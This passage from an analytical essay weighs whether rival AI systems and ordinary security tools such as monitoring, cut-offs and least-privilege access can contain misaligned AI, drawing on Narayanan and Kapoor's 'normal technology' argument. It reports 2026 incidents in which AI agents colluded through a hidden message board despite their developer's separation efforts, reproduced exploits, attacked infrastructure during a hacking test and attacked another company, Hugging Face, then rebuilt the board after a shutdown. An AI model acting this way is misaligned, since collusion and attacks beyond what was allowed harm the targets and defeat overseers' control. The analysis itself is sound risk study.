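A second reply is that a misaligned system would face other AI systems as well as humans. Companies and governments run many AI systems with different owners and instructions, and most would be working for the defence. Human criminals likewise face many opponents, such as police, banks and competitors.

Other AI systems can defend against an attacking one only if they are roughly as capable, are in place where the attack happens, and don't join in. Hugging Face's Chinese model is an encouraging example, since it helped defend a company against an American developer's agents. Copies of the same model can also work against each other when told to, as attacking and defending Claude agents did in the Hack The Box matches.

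The message board is a less encouraging case. Agents with separate tasks cooperated although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which ran on a different model, reproduced one of the exploits. But all the agents belonged to one company and were stuck on similar problems, so they had something to gain from cooperating. It would be more worrying if an agent guarding a company let in another developer's agent. None of the 2026 incidents put a defending agent in that position.

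Rivalry between AI systems also protects people only if the systems' interests conflict over what is at stake. Two rival ransomware gangs, for example, may still both attack the same hospital.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for ordinary tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for treating misaligned AI as a familiar kind of problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect organisations to give AI systems important work slowly, and only after those systems have done well at less important work. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

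They accept that systems will fail, and recommend tools that security engineers already use, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. They also want society to be able to withstand the failures that these tools don't prevent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

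The incidents give this view considerable support. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. The most effective remedies were fairly conventional, and the developers already had many of them.

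The order in which these systems gained access fits less well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to be proven before it can do much damage. But the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had not been proven, and OpenAI never meant to release it. It could still reach valuable systems because developers run their newest models on their own networks, with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Market caution offers little protection at that stage because customers have not yet had a chance to refuse the product.

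Their argument therefore needs two premises: early failures must be small enough to survive, and the people responsible must act on them. The early failures of 2026 met the first premise but not the second. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know what the board was. They rebuilt the software store and restarted the tests, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July.
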